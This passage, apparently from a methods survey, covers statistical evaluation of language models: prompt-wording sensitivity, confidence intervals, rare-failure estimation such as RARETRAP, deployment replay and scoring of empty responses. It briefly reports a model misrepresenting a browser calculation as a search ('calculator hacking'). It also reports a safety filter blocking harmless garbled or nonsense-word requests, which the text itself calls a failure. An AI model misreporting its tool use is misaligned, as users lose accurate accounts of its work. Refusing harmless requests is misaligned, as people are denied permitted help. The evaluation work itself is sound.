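1. The different wordings ask for the same thing.
2. A reliable model would answer them equally well.
3. The model's scores differ between wordings.
4. The scores differ because the quality of the answers differs.

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) disputes the fourth premise. Many earlier studies scored models with rigid rules. Some looked for an exact string in the reply, and others ignored the reply and compared the probabilities the model gave to the options. If a new prompt leads a model to write "the second option" instead of "B", an exact match fails even though the answer is right.

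Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six tests with 12 prompt templates each, and scored the results both with rigid rules and with a language model as judge. On a multiple-choice science test, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates was 28 percentage points under the rules and 0.5 points under the judge. The average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates rose from 0.30 with the rules to 0.92 with the judge. The rules for one of the maths tests were less rigid and accepted equivalent expressions such as 1/2 and 0.5. On that test, the rankings were about equally stable with the rules (0.959) and the judge (0.965), which is good evidence that rigid matching caused the instability on the other tests.

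This is a strong objection to much of the older evidence. A spread computed by exact matching may largely measure how often a format leads the model to phrase its answer in the expected way. Sclar and colleagues' own results fit this. Their median spread rose from 7.5 points to between 12 and 28, depending on the model, when they switched from comparing option probabilities to exact matching. But Hua and colleagues' analysis of individual questions shows considerable variation that grading can't explain.

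For this analysis, people graded the answers to 50 questions from each test under all 12 templates, using one model per test. On 73% of the questions, the answers were either all correct or all incorrect. Hua and colleagues present this as evidence that templates have minimal impact, but it also means that 27% of questions changed correctness at least once. On GPQA, a difficult science test, the proportion with a constant result was only 52%. (Random guessing among four options would give about 3%, so the model was far from guessing afresh each time.)

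Both findings can be true because independent changes cancel out in a large test. Suppose the variance due to wording is 0.05 per question, which is substantial for pass-or-fail scores. If a new template affects each of 1,000 questions independently, the average score has a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{0.05/1000}$, or 0.7 percentage points. People can therefore rely on the average to choose between models, but not to judge the answer to a single question.

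The other premises also need care. Faulty paraphrases violate the first, and differences between runs can produce the third even if wording has no effect. As for the second, a model that barely knows an answer may get it right half the time under any wording. It would look sensitive to wording in a test that runs each wording once, but its real problem is weak knowledge. Studies that use each wording once at temperature zero can't fully rule this out.

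When answers are graded fairly, rewording a question usually has little effect on a current model's average score, but it changes the result for a sizeable minority of questions, particularly difficult ones. This is still a defect for users whose wording happens to get a worse result.

### How many wordings to test

*ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to choose the number of wordings before testing. It builds on an earlier benchmark, *SEAM* (Lior, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024), which drew ten random combinations of instruction wording, examples, order and questions for each test. Some models and tasks need far more combinations than others, though ten was a reasonable guess.

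The newer method treats the wordings in a test as a random sample from all acceptable wordings. A sample is large enough if its average accuracy is unlikely to be far from the average over all of them. In symbols, $n$ wordings suffice if

$$P\left(\left|\hat{\mu}_n - \mu\right| > \epsilon\right) < \delta$$

where $\hat{\mu}_n$ is the average from the sample and $\mu$ is the true average. The paper recommends $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.1$, which means being within one percentage point at least 90% of the time. It has four steps:

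1. Choose $\epsilon$ and $\delta$.
2. Define the acceptable variations, such as instruction wordings, the order of the options and the symbols that separate them.
3. Run one inexpensive reference model on a large number of random variations (the study used 100). Draw many smaller samples from these results, and find the smallest size at which nearly all samples have an average within $\epsilon$ of the average over all 100.
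4. Test every model on that number of random variations, and report the whole distribution of scores.

A small model can be used to choose the number of variations. On the benchmarks tested, Llama-3.1-8B needed at least as many variations as the larger Llama-3.3-70B, so the number it needed was enough for both.

A standard approximation shows roughly what to expect. If accuracy has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across wordings, the required number is about $(1.645\,\sigma/\epsilon)^2$:

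| Standard deviation across wordings | Wordings needed for ±1 point |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 3 |
| 2 points | 11 |
| 3 points | 25 |
| 7 points | 133 |

The largest variance that Lior and colleagues report is 0.0051, a standard deviation of about 7 points. By this formula, 100 variations would be too few for that case. The procedure can't reveal this, because a sample of all 100 variations always has the same average as the full set. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* found a worse form of this problem in its own rule for choosing the number of runs. With only two to five runs available, the rule was automatically met at the last run in 48 of 98 cases.

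The definition also requires the estimated variance to be within $\epsilon$ of the true variance. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01 and the true variances are 0.0051 or less, an estimate of zero would pass. A tester who wants to know the variance, and not just the average, would need a much smaller $\epsilon$ for the variance.

Only part of the variance in these experiments comes from wording. For SimpleQA, each variation used a different random set of 1,000 questions. At an accuracy of 40%, this alone produces a variance of about 0.0002, as large as several of the variances in the study. GPT-4o also ran at a temperature of 1, which adds variance from token sampling. A tester can isolate the effect of wording by keeping the questions fixed and running each wording several times.

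### Standard errors and repeated runs

A test with 100 questions, five wordings and four runs produces 2,000 responses, but it doesn't contain 2,000 independent pieces of evidence. If a question is too hard for the model, all 20 of its responses will probably be wrong. The standard error has to take this into account, and the simplest way is to average the scores within each question and then treat each question as one observation:

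$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{q=1}^{n}\left(\bar{y}_q - \bar{y}\right)^2}$$

Statisticians call this clustering by question. In terms of the three parts of the variance, the result is approximately

$$\text{SE}^2 \approx \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{nk} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{sampling}}}{nkm}$$

More wordings and runs do nothing to shrink the question term. With the variances from the four-question example (0.125, 0.0625 and 0.0625), four ways of spending 2,000 responses compare as follows:

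| Questions | Wordings | Runs | Standard error | Can separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 4 | 3.8 points | All three parts |
| 200 | 5 | 2 | 2.7 points | All three parts |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1 | 1.4 points | Questions from the rest |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 points | Nothing |

Treating the 2,000 responses in the first row as independent would give a standard error of 1.1 points, less than a third of the correct value. Using as many questions as possible is best for measuring average accuracy, but 200 questions with five wordings and two runs is a sensible compromise for finding out why scores vary.

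To measure the effect of noise, the tester should subtract each question's clean average from its noisy average and apply the same formula to these differences. This removes most of the variation due to question difficulty. For example, suppose a test has 200 questions, with one response to each version, and noise turns 10% of results from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right. The loss is 6 points, with a standard error of 2.6. At an accuracy of about 80%, treating the clean and noisy scores as unrelated would give a standard error of about 4 points, making the loss hard to distinguish from chance.

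The formula assumes that each question has its own wordings. If the tester applies the same few templates to every question, a bad template lowers the whole average, and adding questions doesn't help. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a study of a temporary dip in performance during training, deals with this by bootstrapping, which means recomputing the result on many random resamples of the data. The stricter version of its bootstrap resamples the sentence templates first and then the items within each one. The study had only three or four templates, and even ten thousand resamples can't make up for that. The paper warns that the resulting intervals rest on very few groups, and it also reports intervals clustered by item.

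For the number of runs, *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* uses a rule from Miller (2024), which is to increase the number of runs $K$ until

$$\frac{\text{average variance within a question}}{K} \ll \text{variance of the question averages}$$

*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes a pilot test that runs 100 random questions ten times each to estimate both variances. In the four-question example, the sampling variance is 0.0625 and the variance between questions is 0.125. Averaging four runs of each question reduces the sampling variance to about an eighth of the variance between questions, so further runs would add little precision to the overall average.

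Estimating how often one prompt fails takes more runs. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) points out that a single response is least informative when the model succeeds about half of the time. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that estimates of a prompt's failure rate levelled off after about 20 to 50 runs in safety tests. That is enough to tell a prompt that fails 10% of the time from one that fails 50% of the time. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs would most likely not appear in so few, so estimating its probability requires other methods. Using a language model as a judge adds further variation, which the tester can measure by having it grade the same response several times.

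## Estimating the probability of rare failures

Suppose a developer sends a chatbot 200 noisy messages and gets no empty responses. The true rate of empty responses could still be about 1.5%. At that rate, 200 messages would produce no empty responses about 5% of the time ($0.985^{200} \approx 0.05$), so the developer can rule out only higher rates with 95% confidence. A service that handles a million such messages a day would return about 15,000 empty responses at a rate of 1.5%.

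### What a small test can rule out

With no failures in $n$ independent trials, the highest rate that fits the result at 95% confidence is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The trials have to be separate messages, not repeated runs of a few.

When a test does find failures, the exact interval for a proportion, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, gives a lower limit $p_L$ and an upper limit $p_U$. If $X$ is the number of failures in $n$ trials and the test found $k$, the limits satisfy

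$$P(X \ge k \mid p_L) = 0.025 \qquad\qquad P(X \le k \mid p_U) = 0.025$$

At any rate below $p_L$, so many failures would be too unlikely, and at any rate above $p_U$, so few would be.

| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in 200 | 0% | 0% to 1.83% |
| 1 in 200 | 0.5% | 0.013% to 2.75% |
| 10 in 2,000 | 0.5% | 0.24% to 0.92% |
| 100 in 20,000 | 0.5% | 0.41% to 0.61% |

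(The first row gives 1.83% and not 1.5% because the interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side. A tester who wants only an upper limit can allow the whole 5% there.)

A single failure in 200 trials leaves a range of more than 200 to 1. For rare failures, precision depends almost entirely on how many failures the test finds, since the standard error relative to the rate is about $1/\sqrt{k}$. A relative error of 20% takes about 25 failures, however many trials that requires:

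| Rate | Trials with no failures to rule out a higher rate | Trials to estimate the rate within about 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 25,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 250,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 25 million |

Even the middle column is optimistic, because a test that large will probably turn up a failure unless the true rate is well below the target. If the true rate is a tenth of the target, the chance of seeing no failures is about 74%.

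### How RARETRAP works

RARETRAP, which Eshra and colleagues published in September 2026, reaches a rare event in stages. An event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 is hard to sample directly, but it can be split into three steps that each have a probability of 1 in 10 and are easy to sample.

A tail probability also needs a precise distribution of inputs, and RARETRAP constructs one from random numbers:

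1. A program draws 200 numbers from a bell curve. Together they form a vector $z$.
2. For each of 40 positions in the prompt, it rotates $z$ in a different way and places the result in the embedding space of an open model, called the surrogate.
3. At each position it picks the surrogate's token with the nearest embedding, and it joins the 40 tokens into a text.
4. It sends the text to the model under test and gives the response a severity score.

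In symbols, the point for position $\ell$ is

$$e_\ell(z) = \mu + C^{1/2} Q R_\ell z$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the surrogate's token embeddings and $C$ is their covariance, which describes how they spread out. $Q$ maps the 200 numbers into the larger embedding space, and $R_\ell$ is the rotation. The program draws $Q$ and the rotations at random once and then leaves them alone, so a given $z$ always produces the same text. The resulting texts are garbled input in a mixture of scripts. The model under test can be a hosted one, since the method uses only its responses.

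The first of two severity scores is the length of the response, with a threshold of 20,000 tokens. The second, with a threshold of 0.99, measures repetition as $1 - D_2 D_3 D_4$, where $D_n$ is the share of distinct sequences among all sequences of $n$ tokens in the response. If each word is one token, "no wait no wait no wait" has $D_2 = 2/5$, $D_3 = 2/4$ and $D_4 = 2/3$, for a score of 0.87.

The program starts with 200 prompts. If at least 20 responses pass the threshold, it reports the plain proportion and stops. Otherwise it extends the set to 1,000 prompts and sets the first intermediate threshold at the score that the 100 most severe responses reached. It then makes nine small random changes in succession to each of the vectors behind those 100 responses. It accepts a change only if the new response still reaches the intermediate threshold, and otherwise counts the previous vector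 again. A further rule keeps the vectors in proportion to the original bell curve. This produces a second set of 1,000, all past the first intermediate threshold, and takes 900 new calls to the model. The program repeats the process with higher thresholds until at least a tenth of a set passes the final threshold.

If $F_1, F_2, \dots$ are the increasingly severe events and $F$ is the final one, the probability is a product:

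$$P(F) = P(F_1)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1)\cdots P(F \mid F_{m-1}) \approx 0.1^{\,m-1} \times \frac{n_F}{1000}$$

where $m-1$ is the number of completed levels and $n_F$ is the number of responses in the last set that pass the final threshold.

For Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, the longest tenth of responses in the first set had at least 637 tokens. Among responses that long, the longest tenth had at least 1,267 tokens, and 930 of 1,000 responses of that length passed 20,000. The estimated probability of passing 20,000 tokens is therefore $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.93 = 0.0093$, from $1000 + 900 + 900 = 2800$ calls. Most of this model's responses to garbled input end fairly soon, but those that reach 1,267 tokens rarely stop before 20,000.

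### How accurate the estimates are

At a probability of 0.0093, sampling in stages has little advantage over direct sampling. Direct sampling with the same 2,800 calls would find about 26 runaway generations, enough for a relative error of about 20%. The advantage grows as the event gets rarer. At a probability of 0.0003, direct sampling with 3,700 calls would find about one.

Eshra and colleagues checked four of their estimates against direct sampling. They ran RARETRAP five times for each, and the average of the five runs always fell within the exact 95% interval from the direct samples. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities in those checks, so the method is least tested for the smallest estimates, where it is most useful.

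Other results in the paper suggest how far off a single estimate can be. When the researchers raised the threshold for Nemotron-Nano from 20,000 tokens to 100,000, the estimated probability rose from 0.0093 to 0.0150. For Qwen3-14B, it rose from 0.0039 at 20,000 tokens to 0.0076 at 32,768. Any response that passes the higher threshold also passes the lower one, so with the same prompts the true probability can't rise. The increases could come from chance in the sampling or from a new draw of the random matrices. In either case, a twofold difference between two models' estimates is weak evidence that their true probabilities differ.

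The sampling method, subset simulation, comes from structural engineering. According to *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (Kanjilal and Bect, 2026), when failures occur in several separate regions of the input space, the chains of small changes can stay trapped in one of them and give a wrong probability. Runaway generations take several different forms, so they may well come from separate regions. Eshra and colleagues also acknowledge that many responses have exactly the same score, which means the program can't separate out an exact top tenth.

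### Runaway generation on garbled input

The table shows how likely each of the ten open models is to give a response longer than 20,000 tokens. In the first column, every model received prompts from the same distribution, with Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate. In the second, each model was its own surrogate, except Qwen3.8-27B and Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, for which the surrogate was Qwen2.5-0.5B.

| Model | Shared prompts | Other prompts | Larger ÷ smaller |
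|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.385 | 0.995 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.160 | 0.350 | 2.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0904 | 0.0191 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.0721 | 0.0863 | 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0182 | 0.305 | 17 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.0163 | 0.0039 | 4.2 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 0.0093 | 0.545 | 59 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.0039 | 0.0033 | 1.2 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.0013 | 0.0067 | 5.1 |

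The paper's text gives the range on the shared prompts as 0.0039 to 1.0, but the paper reports a lower figure for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning. Phi-4-reasoning's figure of 1.000 comes from 200 runaway generations in 200 trials, which by the same arithmetic as before puts the true probability above 98.5%. The three highest figures belong to models that reason before answering, and Eshra and colleagues connect this to earlier findings that such models overthink trivial or meaningless inputs. Reasoning can't be the whole explanation, since some models near the bottom of the table also reason.

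The researchers also tested two hosted models from early 2026 on the shared prompts. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning effort, passed 20,000 tokens with a probability of 0.0131. In nearly all of those responses, hidden reasoning used up the token limit and left no visible text, so about one garbled prompt in 76 produced an empty response even with room for 20,000 tokens. Tighter limits would cut off far more responses, since a tenth of GPT-5.4's responses reached the first intermediate threshold of 3,706 tokens.

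At high reasoning effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave responses longer than 20,000 tokens with a probability of 0.000335. A tenth of its responses had at least 878 tokens, 1% had at least 1,719, and 0.1% had at least 8,118. The probability of a response longer than 6,000 tokens was therefore at least 0.001 at high effort, compared with 0.000233 at medium effort.

The comparison between the two hosted models is not quite fair, because the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the reference prompts for Claude, and a blocked prompt presumably has little chance of producing a long response. If blocked prompts never produce one, Claude's probability on the remaining 27% is about 0.0012, still only a tenth of GPT-5.4's. The blocking is also a failure, because the sender of a garbled message should get a request for clarification, and it was more than 2,000 times as common as the runaway generations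 that the experiment was designed to measure.

### When a model writes that it should ask, and continues

In the transcripts, these failures often occur after the model has worked out the right reply. Nemotron-Nano wrote that it should ask for clarification because the message contained no specific question. It then added that the user might expect an answer anyway, and generated another 19,498 tokens of analysis about corrupted files and character encodings. About 1,700 tokens into its response, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B wrote "I'm confused" and that it needed to stop, but it continued for some 18,000 more tokens. GPT-OSS-20B repeated "Wait, I'm stuck" until it reached the limit.

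Other responses repeated a sentence and changed one word each time. Qwen3.5-9B listed more than 370 things it could mention being able to write, including code, stories, poems, "dragon", "phoenix" and eventually parts of the body, and rejected each one. Mistral-7B wrote both sides of an invented conversation about the history of the United States, so its response is both an irrelevant reply and a runaway generation. OLMo-3-7B correctly described the input as some kind of encoded text, then repeated a single Korean character thousands of times and switched to a lion emoji for the rest.

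Some of the extreme responses were still useful to the user. One response from GPT-OSS-20B passed the repetition threshold after only 636 tokens, most of them the word "Short", and then ended with a polite question about what the user meant. A user of an application that hides the reasoning would have seen a good reply. Another response from the same model contained about 2,000 tokens on whether a content policy applied to a stray word in the string, and ended with a stock refusal.

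These examples are hand-picked, but they show that a model can write the correct response and still not end its turn, so better recognition of garbled input probably wouldn't be enough to prevent the problem. A higher token limit wouldn't prevent it either. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B exceeded even a 100,000-token threshold on 11.5% of the shared prompts.

### Do these strings resemble what users send?

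These probabilities can't be failure rates for ordinary users, because hardly anyone sends a chatbot 40 random tokens from a dozen scripts. A badly decoded file pasted into a chat would come closest, while a misspelled question about eggs is very different. Eshra and colleagues agree, and call the probabilities "controlled reference measures" for comparing models on the same inputs.

The comparison between models also depends on which garbled strings the tester uses. Changing the surrogate changed Nemotron-Nano's probability 59-fold, which the paper rounds up to two orders of magnitude. Only Qwen3.8-27B and Nemotron-3.5-Lightning were tested on the same two sets of prompts. Qwen3.8-27B was worse on both, by a factor of 55 on one and 13 on the other. The order of the models may therefore be more reliable than the size of the gap, though two models are very little evidence.

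Smaller choices about the input also affect the results. With prompts of 20, 40 and 80 tokens from Qwen3-0.6B, the probability for Qwen3-14B fell from 0.010 to 0.0039 to 0.0009, while for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B it rose from 0.135 to 0.160 to 0.260. Another experiment used a simpler random mapping that ignores how the embeddings are spread out, and Nemotron-Nano's median response to strings built from its own tokens dropped from the 20,000-token limit to 592 tokens. A model can handle one kind of garbled input well and another very badly.

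To convert a reference probability into a failure rate for a real service, a developer needs to know how common such input is. If one message in 10,000 were as garbled as these, and GPT-5.4 failed on 1.31% of them, garbled input would cause about 1.3 empty responses per million messages. This estimate is proportional to the share of garbled messages, which nobody has published.

### Replaying real conversations

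The most direct way to avoid the objection is to test on messages people have sent. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, cut off real ChatGPT conversations after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next response. A language model then checked each response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. After the model's release, the researchers compared the predicted rates with the real ones.

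In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4, off by a factor of 21, was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2. Overall, the replay did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor, although it did better in 8 of the 11 categories in which the rate changed by at least half.

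Williams and colleagues calculated in advance the lowest rate at which their audit could reliably detect a new kind of misbehaviour. They assumed that the audit would notice anything that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. A behaviour with a rate of 0.00286% would occur 20 times on average in that many conversations, with a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. They chose 0.5% so that, with up to ten new behaviours, the chance of missing at least one would stay below 5%. For known behaviours, OpenAI puts the practical limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages.

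A sample with no failures would give a forecast of zero, which can't be right for anything that later happens. The researchers therefore add half a failure and half a success:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{K + \tfrac{1}{2}}{N + 1}$$

For no failures in 200 trials, this gives 0.25%. It's a better single guess than zero, but it isn't an upper limit.

None of the 20 categories covered empty or default replies. The method would suit empty responses, because a program can count them without a judge and real messages already contain typos. But the largest errors arose mainly because the replay software behaved differently from the live service. To predict empty responses, a replay would have to copy the service's token limits, stop sequences and parsers exactly. Outside researchers can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations with older versions of ChatGPT. Predictions based on it were off by a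 factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists deployment simulation among the company's current methods.

### Forecasting from a small sample

For failures too rare to appear in a test, one option is to extrapolate from near misses. A message that gets a good answer today may still have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each run. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the message's elicitation probability $p$, and found that the highest values grow in a regular way as the number of messages increases. They convert each probability into a score,

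$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test,

$$\ln \frac{1}{n} = a\psi + b$$

where $1/n$ is the share of messages with a score of at least $\psi$. Extending the line gives the highest probability to expect among a larger number of messages.

For empty responses in an open model, the relevant probability is that of the end token at the first step. Suppose that it is at least 0.0001 for the top 1% of messages and at least 0.001 for the top 0.1%. Then $-\ln p$ falls from 9.21 to 6.91, or to 75% of its earlier value, and the method assumes that it falls by the same factor with every tenfold increase in messages:

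| Messages | Highest probability to expect |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.0056 |
| 100,000 | 0.021 |

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all sample sizes, 72% were within a factor of ten, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold, so a minority must have been very far off. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake, and the forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

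The line is fitted to ten points, and it assumes that later messages come from the same distribution as the test and that the risk rises smoothly. The second assumption can fail. For example, if a parser drops every answer containing a certain character, most messages have a failure probability of exactly zero and a few have a probability of one. A small test in which that character never appeared would show no trend to extend.

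### Searching for failures and correcting for the search

Another approach is to look for failures on purpose and then correct for having done so. Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution $q$ in which failures are common, and weights each one by how much rarer it is in the real distribution $p$:

$$P(\text{failure}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}(x \text{ fails})\right]$$

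Suppose a model often fails on messages with a certain under-trained token, which occurs in one message in a million. A tester puts the token into 500 of 1,000 test messages, and 150 of those 500 fail. Each failure is weighted by the token's normal frequency divided by its frequency in the test, $10^{-6}/0.5$, so the estimated rate of these failures is $0.15 \times 2 \times 10^{-6}$, or 3 in 10 million. Direct sampling would need tens of millions of messages to find a few of them.

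*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested methods for estimating how often random input makes a particular token the model's first choice. The models were very small, with one, two or four layers, and the tokens had between a 1 in a billion and a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the first choice. Each method could call the model 65,536 times, and the researchers used about 4.3 billion calls to obtain the true values. If the token is the end token, its chance of being the first choice is the probability of an empty response under greedy decoding.

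Importance sampling gave the best estimates, but if its search finds no failures, the estimate will be far too low. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried extrapolating from the model's internal vectors. One version splits each vector into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs, so 65,536 real samples yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This beat direct sampling but not importance sampling. It also assumes that the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

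They scored an estimate $\hat{p}$ of a true probability $p$ by

$$\frac{p}{\hat{p}} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat{p}} - 1$$

An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, while one ten times too high gets 1.4. Penalizing underestimates more heavily suits safety work. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a wider family of such scores and an estimator that multiplies conditional probabilities over successive levels, much as RARETRAP does. This estimator also estimates the probability of a single token, so it can't directly measure the length or relevance of a whole response.

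Williams and colleagues suggest combining the search with real traffic, by oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling afterwards. Suppose that one message in 1,000 is garbled, and a tester sends 5,000 garbled messages and 5,000 ordinary ones. If 65 of the garbled messages and none of the ordinary ones come back empty, garbled input accounts for about 13 empty responses per million messages. But finding no failures in 5,000 ordinary messages is consistent with a rate as high as 0.06%, or 600 per million. To lower that limit, the tester has to send more ordinary messages.

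## Scoring and reporting responses that contain no answer

Testers have to decide how to handle an empty response, and their choice can determine which of two models scores higher. The usual options are to score the response as zero, leave it out, send the request again or, in a safety test, count it as a safe refusal.

### What each policy does to a score

Excluding responses that contain no answer gives the average score of the answers alone, while scoring those responses as zero multiplies that average by the share of responses that contain an answer. For example, if two models each receive 100 requests, Model A might answer 90 of them with an average score of 80 points, and Model B might answer all 100 with an average of 75. Model A ranks higher if its 10 failures are excluded, but counting them as zeros lowers its average to 72, below Model B's.

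| Policy | Model A | Model B | Responses counted for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score as zero | 72.0 | 75.0 | 100 |
| Exclude | 80.0 | 75.0 | 90 |
| Rerun once, if failures are random | 79.2 | 75.0 | 100 |
| Rerun once, if the same requests always fail | 72.0 | 75.0 | 100 |

The fourth policy, used in safety tests, counts blank responses as safe. If model A answers 90 of 100 prompts and leaves the rest blank, model B answers all 100, and 10% of each model's answers are unsafe, then model A gives 9 unsafe responses and model B gives 10. Model A therefore scores 91% and model B 90%, although model A's answers are no safer.

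Scoring failures as zero reflects what users get. *JMed48k* (Xun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, gives zero for refusals, unreadable answers, service errors and missing results. Every model's accuracy is therefore calculated over the same 12,484 questions, so no model can raise its accuracy by declining the hard ones.

Those are good reasons to score a missing answer as wrong, but the policy has drawbacks. It counts a provider's timeout against the model, and it penalizes some non-answers that are correct. When the researchers removed the images from questions that came with them, GPT-5 models sometimes left the answer field empty and explained that the figure was missing. Scoring these responses as wrong makes the images look slightly more useful than they would if the models had guessed, so the researchers also ran a test that forced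 a guess.

A score that excludes responses with no answer measures only the quality of the answers given. It is a fair estimate for the whole test only if the missing answers would have been about as good as the others. That is doubtful when hard questions are more likely to use up the token limit.

Rerunning is the best policy when the tester's settings caused the failure, provided that every model gets the same treatment. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, a report on a Brazilian Portuguese model, found that a limit of 512 tokens had cut off up to 32% of responses. They regenerated the responses of all five models they compared at 1,024 tokens. The same token limit still allows some models more text than others, because models divide text into tokens differently. Rerunning only the failures gives an unreliable model extra attempts, so a report should also state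 how often the first attempt failed.

### Failure rates in the LALA benchmark

*The LALA Benchmark* records missing answers in unusual detail. Experts wrote 236 questions about language and literature. In the first run, 17 models received the questions in their original wording, and human graders scored the responses from 0 to 2. The paper converts the average scores to percentages.

A second run followed Lior and colleagues' approach of testing many wordings. It used up to ten reworded versions of 222 of the questions, or 2,131 prompts per model, and 860 of 36,227 responses were failures. These are the rates for each model:

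| Model | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B Base | 22 of 236 (9.3%) | 0 of 2,131 (0%) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 7 of 236 (3.0%) | 27 of 2,131 (1.3%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6 of 236 (2.5%) | 47 of 2,131 (2.2%) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 6 of 236 (2.5%) | 29 of 2,131 (1.4%) |
| Ministral 3 14B Reasoning | 0 of 236 (0%) | 757 of 2,131 (35.5%) |
| The other 12 models | 0 of 2,832 (0%) | 0 of 25,572 (0%) |
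| All models | 41 of 4,012 (1.0%) | 860 of 36,227 (2.4%) |

The overall rate more than doubled, but only because of Ministral Reasoning. Without that model, it fell from 1.1% to 0.3%. The rate fell for each of the four other models that had any failures.

We can't attribute any of these changes to the rewording, because other things changed too. Ministral Reasoning ran at a temperature of 1 in the first run and 0 in the second. At its original rate, the base model would have produced about 200 blanks in the second run, but it produced none. A change that large suggests different software or settings, though the records contain no explanation.

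Some of the rewrites also changed the question. One replaced a request for a "Miltonic sonnet", a specific form, with a request for a sonnet inspired by Milton. In another case, the question's author had inserted the word "genome" into a passage by Kant to see whether models would notice. The rewrite added a question about Kant's theory, which drew attention away from the odd word. To isolate the effect of wording, the researchers would have had to rerun the original questions under the second run's settings.

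The second run contains some evidence about the effect of wording alone. Ministral Reasoning failed on every version of 23 questions, which accounts for at most 230 of its 757 failures. The other failures, at least 527, were on questions it answered in some other wording. The model ran at a temperature of zero, so wording is the obvious explanation, although each version ran only once. The evidence shows only that some rewordings failed and others didn't, not that rewordings fail more often than the originals.

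### The questions that always failed

Claude Fable 5, one of the strongest models in the test, returned no text for any version of three questions. The logs record content filtering for all 47 of its failures in the second run, so a safety filter caused them, not a token limit. One of the three questions was "Analyse this sentence linguistically: precutatording aferts can be retrous." The words are invented, but the request is clear and harmless, and the other 16 models all returned text for it in the first run.

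Another of the three questions was the altered Kant passage. The word "genome" might have triggered a filter for biological risks, but that is a guess. Fable also left all three questions blank in the first run, along with three others, and the records from that run don't include a reason.

Gemma failed on every version of one question, which it had also failed in the first run. GPT-OSS gave at least one usable response to every question, including the seven it had originally left blank, so its failures look more like chance.

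Of Ministral Reasoning's 23 questions, nine had also produced no answer from a different model in the first run, whereas chance alone would produce an overlap of three or four. They include all four questions on which a request to Gemma had failed because the answer field was missing. If these questions provoke very long reasoning, the token limit could explain the overlap. The records can't confirm this because for Ministral Reasoning they hold only token identifiers (the numbers that stand for tokens) and no readable answer. The model may also have written answers that the software failed to convert into text, in which case a score of zero would penalise it for a software error.

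### A comparison that reverses

Ministral Instruct has the same number of parameters as Ministral Reasoning and had no failures in either run. Which of the two is better depends on the policy:

| Comparison | Reasoning | Instruct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded, 222 questions, failures as zeros | 19.3% | 27.9% | −8.6 |
| Reworded, 199 questions, failures excluded | 29.8% | 28.3% | +1.5 |
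| Original wording, 222 questions, no failures | 29.7% | 34.9% | −5.2 |

(GPT-5.6 Sol graded the reworded responses, and people graded the originals.)

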